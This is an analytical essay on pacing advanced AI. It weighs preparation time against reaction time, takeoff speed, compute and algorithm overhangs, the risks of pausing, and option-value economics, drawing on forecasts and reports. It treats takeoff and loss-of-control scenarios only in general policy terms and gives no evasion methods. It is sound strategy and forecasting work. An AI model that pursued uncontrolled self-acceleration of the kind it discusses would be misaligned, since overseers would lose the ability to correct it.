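# Time to prepare or time to react: pacing the arrival of advanced AI

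## What are preparation time and reaction time?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies are trying to build AI systems that do almost all intellectual work better than people. Researchers who study the risks of such systems worry about misuse, accidents, and systems that humans can no longer control. Nearly every proposed remedy takes time. Engineers have to learn how to make the systems reliable, legislatures have to pass laws, and the public has to get used to machines with abilities that no machine had a year earlier.

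Preparation time is the number of months before AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems are doing much of the research themselves. Reaction time is the number of months after that speed-up begins during which people can still study the dangerous systems, or close precursors of them, and act on what they find. Some policies lengthen one but shorten the other, and people who agree that advanced AI is dangerous disagree about which to prioritize.

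### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline is the time from now until AI reaches a stated level of capability. People often leave the level unstated, which causes a lot of confusion. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six end points that people have in mind, including the first system with some particular ability, the first large effect on the physical world, and a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The choice of end point can move the date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), the median date for human-level AI was 2047 on one definition and 2116 on another.

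Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to surpassing top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI systems help design better AI systems, which then help more, so each round of improvement may take less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines three milestones, and takeoff runs roughly from the first to the last. An "automated coder" can replace a company's entire programming staff, a "superhuman AI researcher" makes the human researchers obsolete as well, and a "top-expert-dominating AI" at least equals the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

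Other writers choose different start and end points. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy starts much earlier, at AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (by economic value), and ends at 100%. Davidson's definition counts some months as reaction time that Bostrom's would count as preparation time, so two people who expect the same events can give different answers about how long society will have to react.

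Reaction time also depends on who is reacting. A slide deck on Davidson's model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, distinguishes how quickly AI improves from how quickly its impact on the world grows, and these speeds can differ. Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, prefers to measure takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year. On the fast view she describes, AI gets vastly better within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months, weeks or days. In that world, staff inside an AI company might have half a year of reaction time, while a legislature that waits for visible effects might have almost none.

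"Slow" is relative in this debate. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that the step from automated coder to superintelligence (a somewhat higher bar than matching top experts) would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. Preparation time may be short too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its earlier pace, so it is getting hard to say whether we are still in preparation time or already in reaction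 time.

### What people do with the time

Before takeoff, safety researchers can work with theory and weaker systems, and their numbers have time to grow. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) treats money, researchers and knowledge as compounding, and puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, eight extra years, say from 2027 to 2035, would multiply the community's resources by two to six. Six extra months would add only about 5–12%. So for trades measured in months, growth of the field is probably a smaller benefit of preparation time than the work people can finish in those months.

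During takeoff, researchers can run experiments on the systems they are worried about, or on similar ones. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* applies this to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. If takeoff is slow, many alignment failures will already have appeared in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and plenty of people will have reasons to fix them. If it is fast, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is today, and the people who already worry about it have to do most of the research.

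A month of reaction time may also allow more work than an ordinary month. Forethought points out that a slow takeoff could give researchers a long period with AI systems of roughly human ability that they can still control and use for safety research. Hiring and training a human researcher takes a long time, whereas a company can run many copies of a capable AI at once. But developers will have the same systems and may use them to make AI more capable.

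The division between preparation time and reaction time is less clear for law and institutions. Agencies need staff and legal powers before an emergency, and some political work takes many years to have an effect. For example, a candidate whom donors help into a junior office this year may reach an influential one in a decade. But governments mostly respond to problems they can see, and even then they need time to draft, pass and enforce a rule. Forethought expects a slower takeoff to help most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to address if they saw them coming, such as engineered pandemics or war between great powers, and to help less with slower damage, such as the corruption of human values.

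The public also adapts in both periods. With more preparation time, AI at about its present level spreads through offices, schools and ministries before anything much stronger arrives, and people learn what it gets wrong. More reaction time gives them time to adjust between one large change and the next. Cotra says slowing AI would be worthwhile if it gave people a year or two to absorb technology from 2100 before they had to face technology from 2200.

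### The four combinations

A timeline can be short or long whether takeoff is slow or fast. If we measure the timeline up to the start of takeoff, its length is the preparation time, and the length of takeoff is the most reaction time anyone can have.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | Little preparation, much reaction. Society enters takeoff with roughly today's laws and methods, but can watch problems develop. | Little of either. Whatever researchers and governments have ready now is about all they will have. |
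| **Long timeline** | Much of both. | Much preparation, little reaction. Plans made in advance have to work almost at the first attempt. |

All else equal, a long timeline with a slow takeoff would be the best combination. It has at least as much preparation time and at least as much reaction time as any other, so nobody has to decide which is worth more. But Forethought counts two drawbacks of a long wait: more years of exposure to dangers such as engineered pandemics before there is an AI capable of preventing them, and a greater chance that authoritarian governments lead when takeoff comes. These drawbacks are reasons to value a month of preparation time somewhat less, but they don't make it useless.

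Most disagreement is about cases where gaining one kind of time means losing the other. A measure that lengthened both would be easy to defend on timing grounds, and one that shortened both would need a justification other than safety. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* called short timelines with slow takeoff the safest combination, a position that involves giving up some preparation time in the hope of a slower takeoff.

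### Why a slower takeoff starts earlier

The two axes of the table are not independent, as Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's alignment work, made clear in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI first. That version would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power as the more capable AI that followed. He proposed calling takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

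So if the arrival date of superintelligence is fixed, a slower takeoff means AI has large effects earlier. Suppose AI will surpass top experts 36 months from now. If takeoff lasts 6 months, the world has 30 months to prepare before the upheaval begins. If takeoff lasts 24 months, the world has only 12. The slower takeoff turns 18 months of preparation time into reaction time.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a slightly worse machine has a slightly smaller effect. Chimpanzees are biologically similar to humans but have never come close to building a reactor or a spacecraft. Christiano considered this the best argument for a fast takeoff but did not find it convincing. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, while developers will try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can. His critics doubt that this effort guarantees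 smooth progress, since a system may not be very useful until its last missing component is in place.

The 36-month example also holds the end date fixed, but that date may move. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's summary of his model, finds that timelines get shorter once the model includes the research that weaker AI systems do along the way. This is one reason a gradual takeoff could deliver superintelligence sooner in calendar time, a possibility summed up in the title of another essay, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Cotra thinks a slower takeoff probably starts later. Forethought agrees, because if each improvement in AI is hard to make, the field takes longer both to reach takeoff and to get through it. Both patterns could be real, since Christiano's point is about when the effects of AI arrive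 before a given end date, while Forethought's is about how difficult AI research turns out to be, which nobody chooses.

A slow takeoff can still come soon. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published in November, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose a policy gives up *x* months of preparation and gains *y* months of reaction. Write *P* for the value of a preparation month and *R* for the value of a reaction month, in any common unit, such as the amount by which a month of work lowers the chance of catastrophe. The policy loses *xP* and gains *yR*. It pays only if *yR* is greater than *xP*, or, dividing both sides by *yP*, if

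*R* / *P* > *x* / *y*.

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. The trade is worthwhile only if one month of reaction is worth more than that many months of preparation. Suppose a company builds its next system early, so that takeoff begins 6 months sooner and lasts 3 months longer. The ratio is 6/3, so a month of reaction must be worth more than 2 months of preparation. If, for illustration, each month of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the company gives up a 0.6-point reduction, and each of the 3 added months of reaction must lower the chance by more than 0.2 points. Takeoff also ends 3 months sooner than it otherwise would have.

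The same arithmetic applies to policies that add preparation time but reduce reaction time. A pause, or a limit on development speed like the one Lifland and colleagues call for, might add 6 months of preparation and shorten takeoff by 3. It would then do more good than harm if a reaction month were worth less than 2 preparation months. Someone who thinks a reaction month is worth 5 preparation months and someone who thinks it is worth 1 will disagree about both policies even if they agree on every date.

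The formula makes two simplifying assumptions. First, it treats all months of the same kind as equally valuable. This is reasonable when the trade is small, such as giving up 6 months out of 60, but giving up 6 of only 8 months would mean losing essential work. Second, it assumes the gain is certain. If the company has only an even chance of getting its 3 extra months, and otherwise gets none, the expected gain is 1.5 months and the break-even ratio doubles to 4.

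People usually expect this trade-off because of overhang, the capability gain that developers could make quickly from existing computing power or methods that they do not yet use. A large overhang at the start of takeoff could shorten takeoff, because developers could use up a stock of easy improvements at once. People use the word in several senses. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that when its author asked friends for a definition, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The essay suggests a narrower definition, that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

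Using the ratio therefore requires estimating how many months of each kind a policy exchanges and how much a month of each kind is worth. The months given up are probably easier to estimate, since a developer has some idea of how much sooner it will finish a system if it hurries. The months gained depend on how takeoff would have gone otherwise, which nobody can observe. The value of a month depends on whether researchers can learn something in it that they could not have learned before, and on whether anyone has the time and the will to act on what they learn.

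## Does building AI sooner buy a slower takeoff?

In a 2023 statement, OpenAI gave two reasons to expect a slower takeoff if advanced AI comes soon: developers would find it easier to coordinate, and they would have a smaller overhang of unused computing power. A company that hurries gives up some preparation time. It probably gains reaction time in exchange if these reasons are sound, but not otherwise.

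### The case for hurrying

Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one.
2. Takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts soon.
3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, so it can pay to give up some of the months before.

Few people in this debate dispute that a slower takeoff is safer. OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and it planned to use AI to help people check the output of more complex AI. That plan requires small steps between models, because a model can plausibly help check a slightly stronger successor, but it is much less clear that it can check a far stronger one.

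Proponents of building AI sooner agree that a long timeline with a slow takeoff would be better still, but they think the world probably can't have both, because waiting makes takeoff faster. Chips get cheaper and more plentiful every year, whether or not anyone uses them to train bigger models. If developers stopped scaling for ten years and then resumed, they could take advantage of ten years of chip improvements at once, whereas developers who always train the largest model they can afford have to wait for the next chips before scaling further.

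Lukas Gloor offers the best intuition for building AI sooner, though he rejects the conclusion. In *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* (2023), he imagines that somebody had spent billions of dollars to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, many years earlier. AI would be more advanced today, but alignment researchers would have had all those years to experiment on a real language model, and we might well prefer that world to ours. Gloor thinks the comparison has some merit but doesn't carry over to later models. Researchers learned an unusual amount from GPT-3 about which kind of AI they would be dealing with, and nobody was worried that it might start a takeoff. We can't be sure that the next few rounds of scaling won't start one.

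The coordination half of the argument is that it might be better to reach the dangerous stage while a few companies can still agree to slow down. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading developers. All were Western, most acknowledged that AI could be dangerous, and they needed so much computing power that outsiders could easily identify them. With more time, staff leave to found rivals, Chinese companies catch up, and cheaper computing lets less cautious groups enter the field. OpenAI said that slowing down together "at critical junctures" would likely be important, and that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models.

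This argument has some merit, but hurrying can also increase the number of developers, because it brings impressive products to market earlier and these attract rivals and investors. The coordination half of the argument is also in tension with the overhang half. If a few companies can coordinate well enough to slow down in the middle of takeoff, when the commercial and military stakes are highest, they could probably also agree to end a pause gradually, and then the overhang would do little harm.

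Another problem is that a developer who chooses to hurry can't also choose a slow takeoff, since how fast AI improves once it does its own research depends mostly on the technology. In its own statement, OpenAI was not very confident that takeoff would be slow. Even if the transition started slowly, OpenAI expected it "to happen pretty quickly in the final stages".

### Chips, spending and algorithms

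"Overhang" lumps together three things that developers can hold in reserve, and they can't all be used at the same speed.

A chip overhang exists when the world has many more suitable chips than the largest training runs use. A spending overhang exists when developers could afford a much larger run than any they have paid for. An algorithm overhang exists when better methods of training or using models are already known, or are easy to find, but nobody has applied them yet. A chip factory takes years to build and a new supercomputer takes about a year, but a better algorithm is just text, so a company can use it in all its data centres almost as soon as somebody has tested it. An algorithm overhang is therefore probably the most dangerous kind to have when takeoff begins, and it is also the hardest to detect.

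Gloor's main objection is that hurrying can slow takeoff only if developers have already reached their spending limit when powerful AI arrives. He divides the history of AI training into two phases. During the ramp-up, the largest runs grow quickly because developers are willing to pay more each time and because they use computing more efficiently. After the ramp-up, the leading developers are spending as much as they ever will, and runs grow mainly because chips get cheaper. If powerful AI arrives during the ramp-up, hurrying just makes it arrive sooner, since developers will still have plenty of room to spend more when takeoff begins.

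Anyone who wants to hurry for safety's sake needs to be fairly confident that powerful AI is a long way off, which is an odd belief to combine with a preference for short timelines. A defender could make the weaker argument that we are probably doomed if powerful AI comes during the ramp-up, so policy should aim at the worlds where it comes later. Gloor replies that slowing down too late is the worse mistake because it can't be undone. If developers slow down too early and powerful AI turns out to be more than a decade away, some of them may evade the limits, but their systems won't yet be able to cause a catastrophe.

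### When would a pause backfire?

The overhang argument is mainly used as an argument against pausing. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* examines when limiting the computing power developers may use for training would lead to faster progress later. For that to happen, the limit has to end suddenly or developers have to find a way around it, and progress then has to be able to catch up with where it would have been without the limit.

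A limit could end suddenly if the law behind it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it in a panic about a foreign rival. It could also apply in only one country, so that companies move or competitors abroad overtake them. A legislature has some control over whether these things happen. AI Impacts recommends thinking about how a limit will end when designing it, for example by letting it rise gradually or by replacing it with safety audits of each large run. What developers would do without a limit doesn't matter if the limit is permanent and nobody can evade it.

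AI Impacts describes two extreme possibilities for how a developer catches up after a pause. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a developer that stops for a year jumps back onto the curve when it restarts. In the other, the developer resumes at its old pace and stays a year behind for good. The truth is somewhere in between, and AI Impacts doesn't know where. One way to get a rough sense is to ask how good a model the size of GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, computing power matters most and catching up should be easy. If it would have been much worse, most of the progress came from things that people learned along the way.

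There are good reasons to expect less than full catch-up after a pause. Companies learn how to do very large training runs partly by doing fairly large ones the year before. Successful models also support further AI development by bringing in revenue, investors, talented staff and data about how people use them, and by speeding up research directly. A pause weakens all of these effects. AI Impacts concludes that full catch-up is even less realistic than it would otherwise seem.

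*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay from August 2023, goes further, pointing out that catching up takes a minimum amount of time because many of the steps have to happen in order. After a pause, developers would still have to order chips, build clusters, get their software to run on them, and train one model before they know how to train the next. They would also have fewer chips to order than people assume, because a pause reduces demand for chips and therefore manufacturers' investment in making more and better ones.

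I think the essay's best point concerns the people who worry most about overhang. They tend to believe that safety research is most useful in a short window near the end, perhaps a couple of years long. A pause would shorten that window substantially only if developers used up the overhang within months. If catching up took as long as the slow takeoff would have taken, researchers would lose no time with powerful models. The case for the smooth path also assumes that AI becomes dangerous only at high capability. Suppose capability runs from 0 to 10. Climbing one point a year is better than jumping 10 points at the end of the decade if AI becomes dangerous at 10, but if it becomes dangerous at 2, the smooth climb reaches the danger eight years earlier.

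A commenter on the essay estimated how much larger training runs could become after a three-year pause. New generations of graphics chips, each with four times the performance of the last, would let the same money buy 64 times as much computing. Algorithms improve at least as fast, which brings the total to 4,096. If developers also become willing to spend twice as much each year, the total grows by another factor of 8, and the first run after the pause could be about 32,000 times larger in effect than the last run before it. The commenter added that demand for chips doesn't come only from labs training the largest models, since people would still want them for games and for running existing models.

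Later evidence supports the point about demand. Jaime Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that demand for model output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A cap on the largest training runs would leave that demand in place, so manufacturers would still have strong reason to keep expanding.

The factor of 64 looks too high, though. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Over three years that comes to a factor of about 16, and better chips alone would give less, because this growth also includes an increase in the number of chips. The commenter's figure is more accurate for running models than for training them. According to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity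 grew 4.6× in one year*, capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity rose 2.6 times. Over three years, growth at the faster rate would exceed a factor of 64.

More importantly, most of the 32,000 would have happened without a pause too. The pause only delays the use of these improvements, so the question is still how quickly developers could adopt three years' worth of them.

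Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) discusses methods that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In one example with made-up numbers, a technique makes a run 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If a cap on training limited researchers to small runs, they would have trouble telling such a method from a useless one, which would slow algorithmic progress. But when the cap ended, any such methods they had kept would suddenly become much more valuable. I would guess that the slowdown matters more, because researchers can't easily select for a benefit they can't measure.

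How much overhang a pause creates therefore depends on what it covers. If governments only cap the largest training runs, chip production and most research continue, and the overhang at the end could be large. If they also restrict chip production, the overhang is much smaller, because a factory that opens five years late can't make up the lost output in a few months. A different commenter on the same essay preferred a pause on the most advanced hardware for roughly this reason.

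### A worked example

Suppose that without a pause, takeoff would begin today and last 12 months. Now suppose that all developers instead pause for a year just before takeoff, then make the same progress in 4 months because they can use the chips and ideas that accumulated during the pause.

The pause gives the world 12 more months of preparation but 8 fewer months of reaction, a break-even ratio of 1.5. It does net harm only if a month of reaction is worth more than 1.5 months of preparation. Takeoff also ends in month 16 instead of month 12.

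The result depends heavily on how completely developers catch up:

| Length of takeoff after the pause | Reaction months lost | The pause does net harm if a reaction month is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (no catch-up) | 0 | No value is high enough |
| 8 months | 4 | 3 preparation months |
| 4 months | 8 | 1.5 preparation months |
| 1 month (nearly full catch-up) | 11 | About 1.1 preparation months |

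The ratio never falls below 1. A pause could cost more than 12 months of reaction time only if developers finished takeoff earlier than they would have without it, and catching up can't make that happen. Overhang can therefore make a pause harmful only if a month of reaction time is worth more than a month of preparation time. People who cite overhang as if it settled the matter leave out this premise.

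If the pause has only an even chance of ending suddenly, and governments otherwise lift it slowly enough for takeoff to last the full 12 months, the expected loss is 4 reaction months and the ratio rises to 3.

However, losing 8 of 12 reaction months is too large a loss to value each month equally. Someone who thinks an ordinary reaction month is worth only 1.2 preparation months could still reasonably oppose this pause if they think a 4-month takeoff leaves too little time to do anything useful. The example also ignores how people use the extra chips, which could go to safety experiments during the pause as well as to bigger models after it.

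By the same numbers, a developer that could wait a year but doesn't gives up 12 months of preparation to gain at most 8 months of reaction time, and it gains none if developers would not have caught up anyway.

### Using up one overhang can enlarge another

The example so far has used a single quantity for overhang. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses three, and its author didn't expect the result.

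In the model, an AI system's capability is the sum of the logarithms of three quantities: the money spent on training, the amount of computing a dollar buys, and the capability each unit of computing yields. Takeoff begins when the sum reaches a fixed level. Each term has a maximum, and the term's overhang is how far it is below that maximum when takeoff begins.

Nobody can shrink all three overhangs at once, because the total left over when takeoff begins is fixed. Suppose, with simpler numbers than the model's, that spending can reach 12 points, chips 12 and algorithms 16, and that takeoff begins at 30 of the 40 total points, leaving 10. If developers reach 30 by spending heavily, with 12 points from spending, 8 from chips and 10 from algorithms, the remaining points are 0, 4 and 6. If they spend less and arrive later with better algorithms, say with 8, 9 and 13, the remaining points are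 4, 3 and 3. The faster path leaves twice as many points in algorithms, where AI researchers can make the fastest gains.

In the model, a developer that spends more also starts takeoff with more AI researchers to work on its larger stock of unexploited ideas. A company can run copies of a system on the supercomputer that trained it. If it spends 100 times as much, it might train a system 10 times as large on 10 times as much data. The supercomputer is then 100 times as powerful and each copy needs 10 times as much computing, so the company can run 10 times as many copies. The model assumes diminishing returns to extra copies, so 10 times as many do only about 3 times as much research.

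The author compared a baseline with a world where developers use up the spending reserve three times as fast before takeoff. Without the effect of extra copies, the maximum speed of takeoff rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude of effective computing a year. With it, the speed rose from 24 to 52. These numbers are not forecasts, because the author acknowledges choosing several parameters arbitrarily, including one that makes reserves run down 100 times faster during takeoff than before it. The important result is that spending more to reach takeoff sooner made it faster, the opposite of what the overhang argument predicts.

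The exception is a world where powerful AI is far enough off that spending would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway. Then spending early doesn't change the speed of takeoff, and it gives researchers more years with fairly capable models. This agrees with Gloor's objection, though the arguments differ.

The model also implies that pausing research could make takeoff faster. If a pause holds back algorithms while chips and budgets grow, takeoff begins with many algorithmic improvements still to be found. The author favours improving algorithms sooner, and even a strong open-source community, arguing that it would find many of the easy improvements before takeoff. I find that hard to accept as a practical proposal, because better algorithms would also make takeoff start earlier, and the model measures only the maximum speed of takeoff and leaves out the downsides of an earlier start.

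Davidson, whose takeoff model supplied some of the parameters, objected that the spending reserve doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on producing AI chips, so developers who scale up quickly give it less time to grow. That restores some of the case for hurrying. Another commenter pointed out that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody is in control of it. If developers or governments can hold progress well below its maximum, the size of the reserves matters less than how firmly they can keep it there.

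### How the forecast has held up since 2023

OpenAI and its competitors hurried, so there is now some evidence about whether building AI sooner makes takeoff slower. It can't settle the question, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had waited, but some of the argument's assumptions look less plausible than they did.

The argument's weakest assumption is that chip supply grows at the same rate whether or not developers build AI sooner. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It has since grown more slowly, at 2.5 times a year, but from a far higher base. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, but manufacturers probably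 would not have expanded so quickly without a chatbot that millions of people wanted to use. Building sooner used up existing chips, but it also led manufacturers to make many more.

Altman later sought enormous sums for new chip factories, and a figure of $7 trillion circulated in 2024. Critics noted that this was a strange project for someone who had argued for short timelines because chips were still relatively scarce. If that scarcity keeps takeoff slow, building more factories would make takeoff faster.

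The defence is that chips create an overhang only if they are idle, and these are not. Developers put new chips to work almost immediately and learn from what they build with them, so capability rises steadily and no stock of unused hardware builds up for a better program to exploit. Sevilla's finding that demand is outrunning supply supports this. But a company that believes it is close to automating its own research can move computing from its customers to AI agents that do research within days. On Li's figures, the capacity to run such agents has been growing faster than raw computing power. So even if few chips are idle, a large amount of computing may still be available for a takeoff.

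The larger surprise has been in algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model gets rewards for good results. Ben Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

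That looks a lot like an algorithms overhang. Developers had spent years scaling up their initial training as fast as they could, yet a large improvement was still available from a different method.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. It also reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the most capable yet, with fewer than 10^26 operations, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test ideas. But if developers can advance the frontier with runs of this size while the supply of chips more than doubles every year, they probably have considerable room for larger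 runs. In Gloor's terms, the ramp-up doesn't seem to be over, and in that case hurrying mainly brings takeoff forward.

Progress has also become faster. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. This length doubled around every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, according to a January update (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The first rate multiplies task length by a little over 3 in a year, and the second by about 10. The tasks changed between the two measurements, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is so large that the change in tasks probably doesn't explain all of it.

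If AI is already speeding up its own development, some of this may be the start of takeoff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. According to AP's (2026) summary, Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year before. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

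Karthik Tadepalli, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), thinks the 80% is too high. Research needs both labour and computing power for experiments, and when AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more computing. Tadepalli assumes that progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Once he counts the extra computing separately, AI's share falls below half. This should reassure people who fear that software alone will drive an explosive takeoff, but it also weakens the case that hurrying makes takeoff slower, because it means that the chips built to meet demand for AI are helping to speed up AI research.

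*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing would have stopped any acceleration by now, though a shortage could still limit progress later. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, Davidson expects full automation to make it 2 to 3 times faster, and he doesn't think the world can handle that.

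AI is probably on the short timeline, but a slow takeoff is in doubt. Altman wrote in a Reddit Q&A in January 2025 that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years earlier.

Since 2023, gradual releases have given researchers, officials and several hundred million ordinary users a series of increasingly capable systems to learn from. The shock would have been far worse if developers had held everything back and released a 2026 model as the world's first chatbot. This is the part of OpenAI's case that has held up best, but the benefit comes from releasing systems in small steps, and developers could have taken those steps more slowly.

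Proposals to slow down now face the same difficulty with several inputs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a given milestone. Loss is easy to measure and hard to game, but Kaplan points out that it doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning at all. Lorica notes that developers would probably try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. When they reached the milestone, they would cross the limit with better algorithms and more chips than when they stopped. Setting limits close together would reduce the jump by allowing only a little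 progress at a time. A limit that also counted gains from reinforcement learning would reduce it too, if somebody can work out how to measure them.

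## What is the chance to learn before committing worth?

A developer that stops at a limit until it understands its systems better gives up months of progress in the hope of learning something worth more. Economists have been able to value this trade-off since 1974, when two papers criticised the usual method of deciding whether to build on wild land. The central concept is option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

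### Forests and factories

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied land that an owner can develop now, develop later or leave alone. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the problem to two periods. Development is permanent, and nobody knows how much the land will be worth undeveloped until the start of the second period. Standard cost-benefit analysis replaces the unknown value with its average and picks whichever use looks better today. That undervalues preservation, because only an owner who has left the land alone can use the new information to decide whether to develop it.

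OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives a hypothetical example in which a government waits a period before deciding whether to clear a forest. If the forest turns out to be precious, keeping it yields 320 and clearing it yields 140. If it turns out to be ordinary, keeping it yields 60 and clearing it still yields 140. A government that waits can get 320 if the forest is precious and 140 if it is ordinary. If it commits today to keeping the forest permanently, it gets only 60 if the forest is ordinary.

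Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result while analysing a ring road that would have cut through public forests around Paris. Planners who replace uncertain values with averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

In symbols, the gain from being able to learn before choosing is

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

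where E means the expected value. On the left the owner learns the values and then picks the better use, and on the right the owner picks first. The difference can't be negative, since an owner who learns something can always ignore it. Environmental economists call it quasi-option value.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In one example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, and from next year the price will be $300 or $100 with equal probability. At 10% interest, the factory is worth $600 more than it costs, so the textbook advice is to build. But a company that waits a year and builds only if the price rises has an expected gain of $773, even though it loses a year of sales. Bernanke had already stated the rule for such cases in *Irreversibility,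 Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), which is that a company should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring.

Fisher shows that the forest and factory models have the same mathematical form, and that in both, delay has value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting and is still free to act on it.

The value of being able to learn before committing varies a lot. The OECD found few attempts to measure this "quasi-option value" in environmental decisions. For forests in Costa Rica, it mattered much less than ordinary questions like how to value the benefits to the rest of the world. But in a small survey about water quality in an Iowa lake, the discount people demanded for committing before they could learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

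### A technology that may be dangerous

Suppose a company can build a technology that is safe with probability 0.8 and dangerous with probability 0.2. The safe version is worth 100. The dangerous version is worth −400, and nobody can undo the damage. Gains and losses next period count for 0.9 of what they would count for today. Building now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0.

Now suppose that a company will learn by next period whether the technology is safe, even if no one builds it. If the company waits, it will build only if the technology is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72. The delay reduces its expected gain from safe technology by 8, from 80 to 72, but it avoids an expected loss of 80 from a disaster. If it learned nothing by waiting, it would face the same gamble next period, and waiting would be worth 0.

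In this example, 72 is both the quasi-option value and the amount by which waiting beats building now. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that the two usually differ. Quasi-option value is what learning adds if one waits. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the value of postponing minus what one gives up by doing so.

If the probability of safety rises to 0.99, building now is worth 95, waiting without learning is worth 85.5, and waiting to learn the truth is worth 89.1. The quasi-option value is 3.6, but the company should still build now, because waiting would leave it 5.9 worse off. So delay is justified only if what we would learn is worth more than the time we would lose.

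### When only the next step can teach

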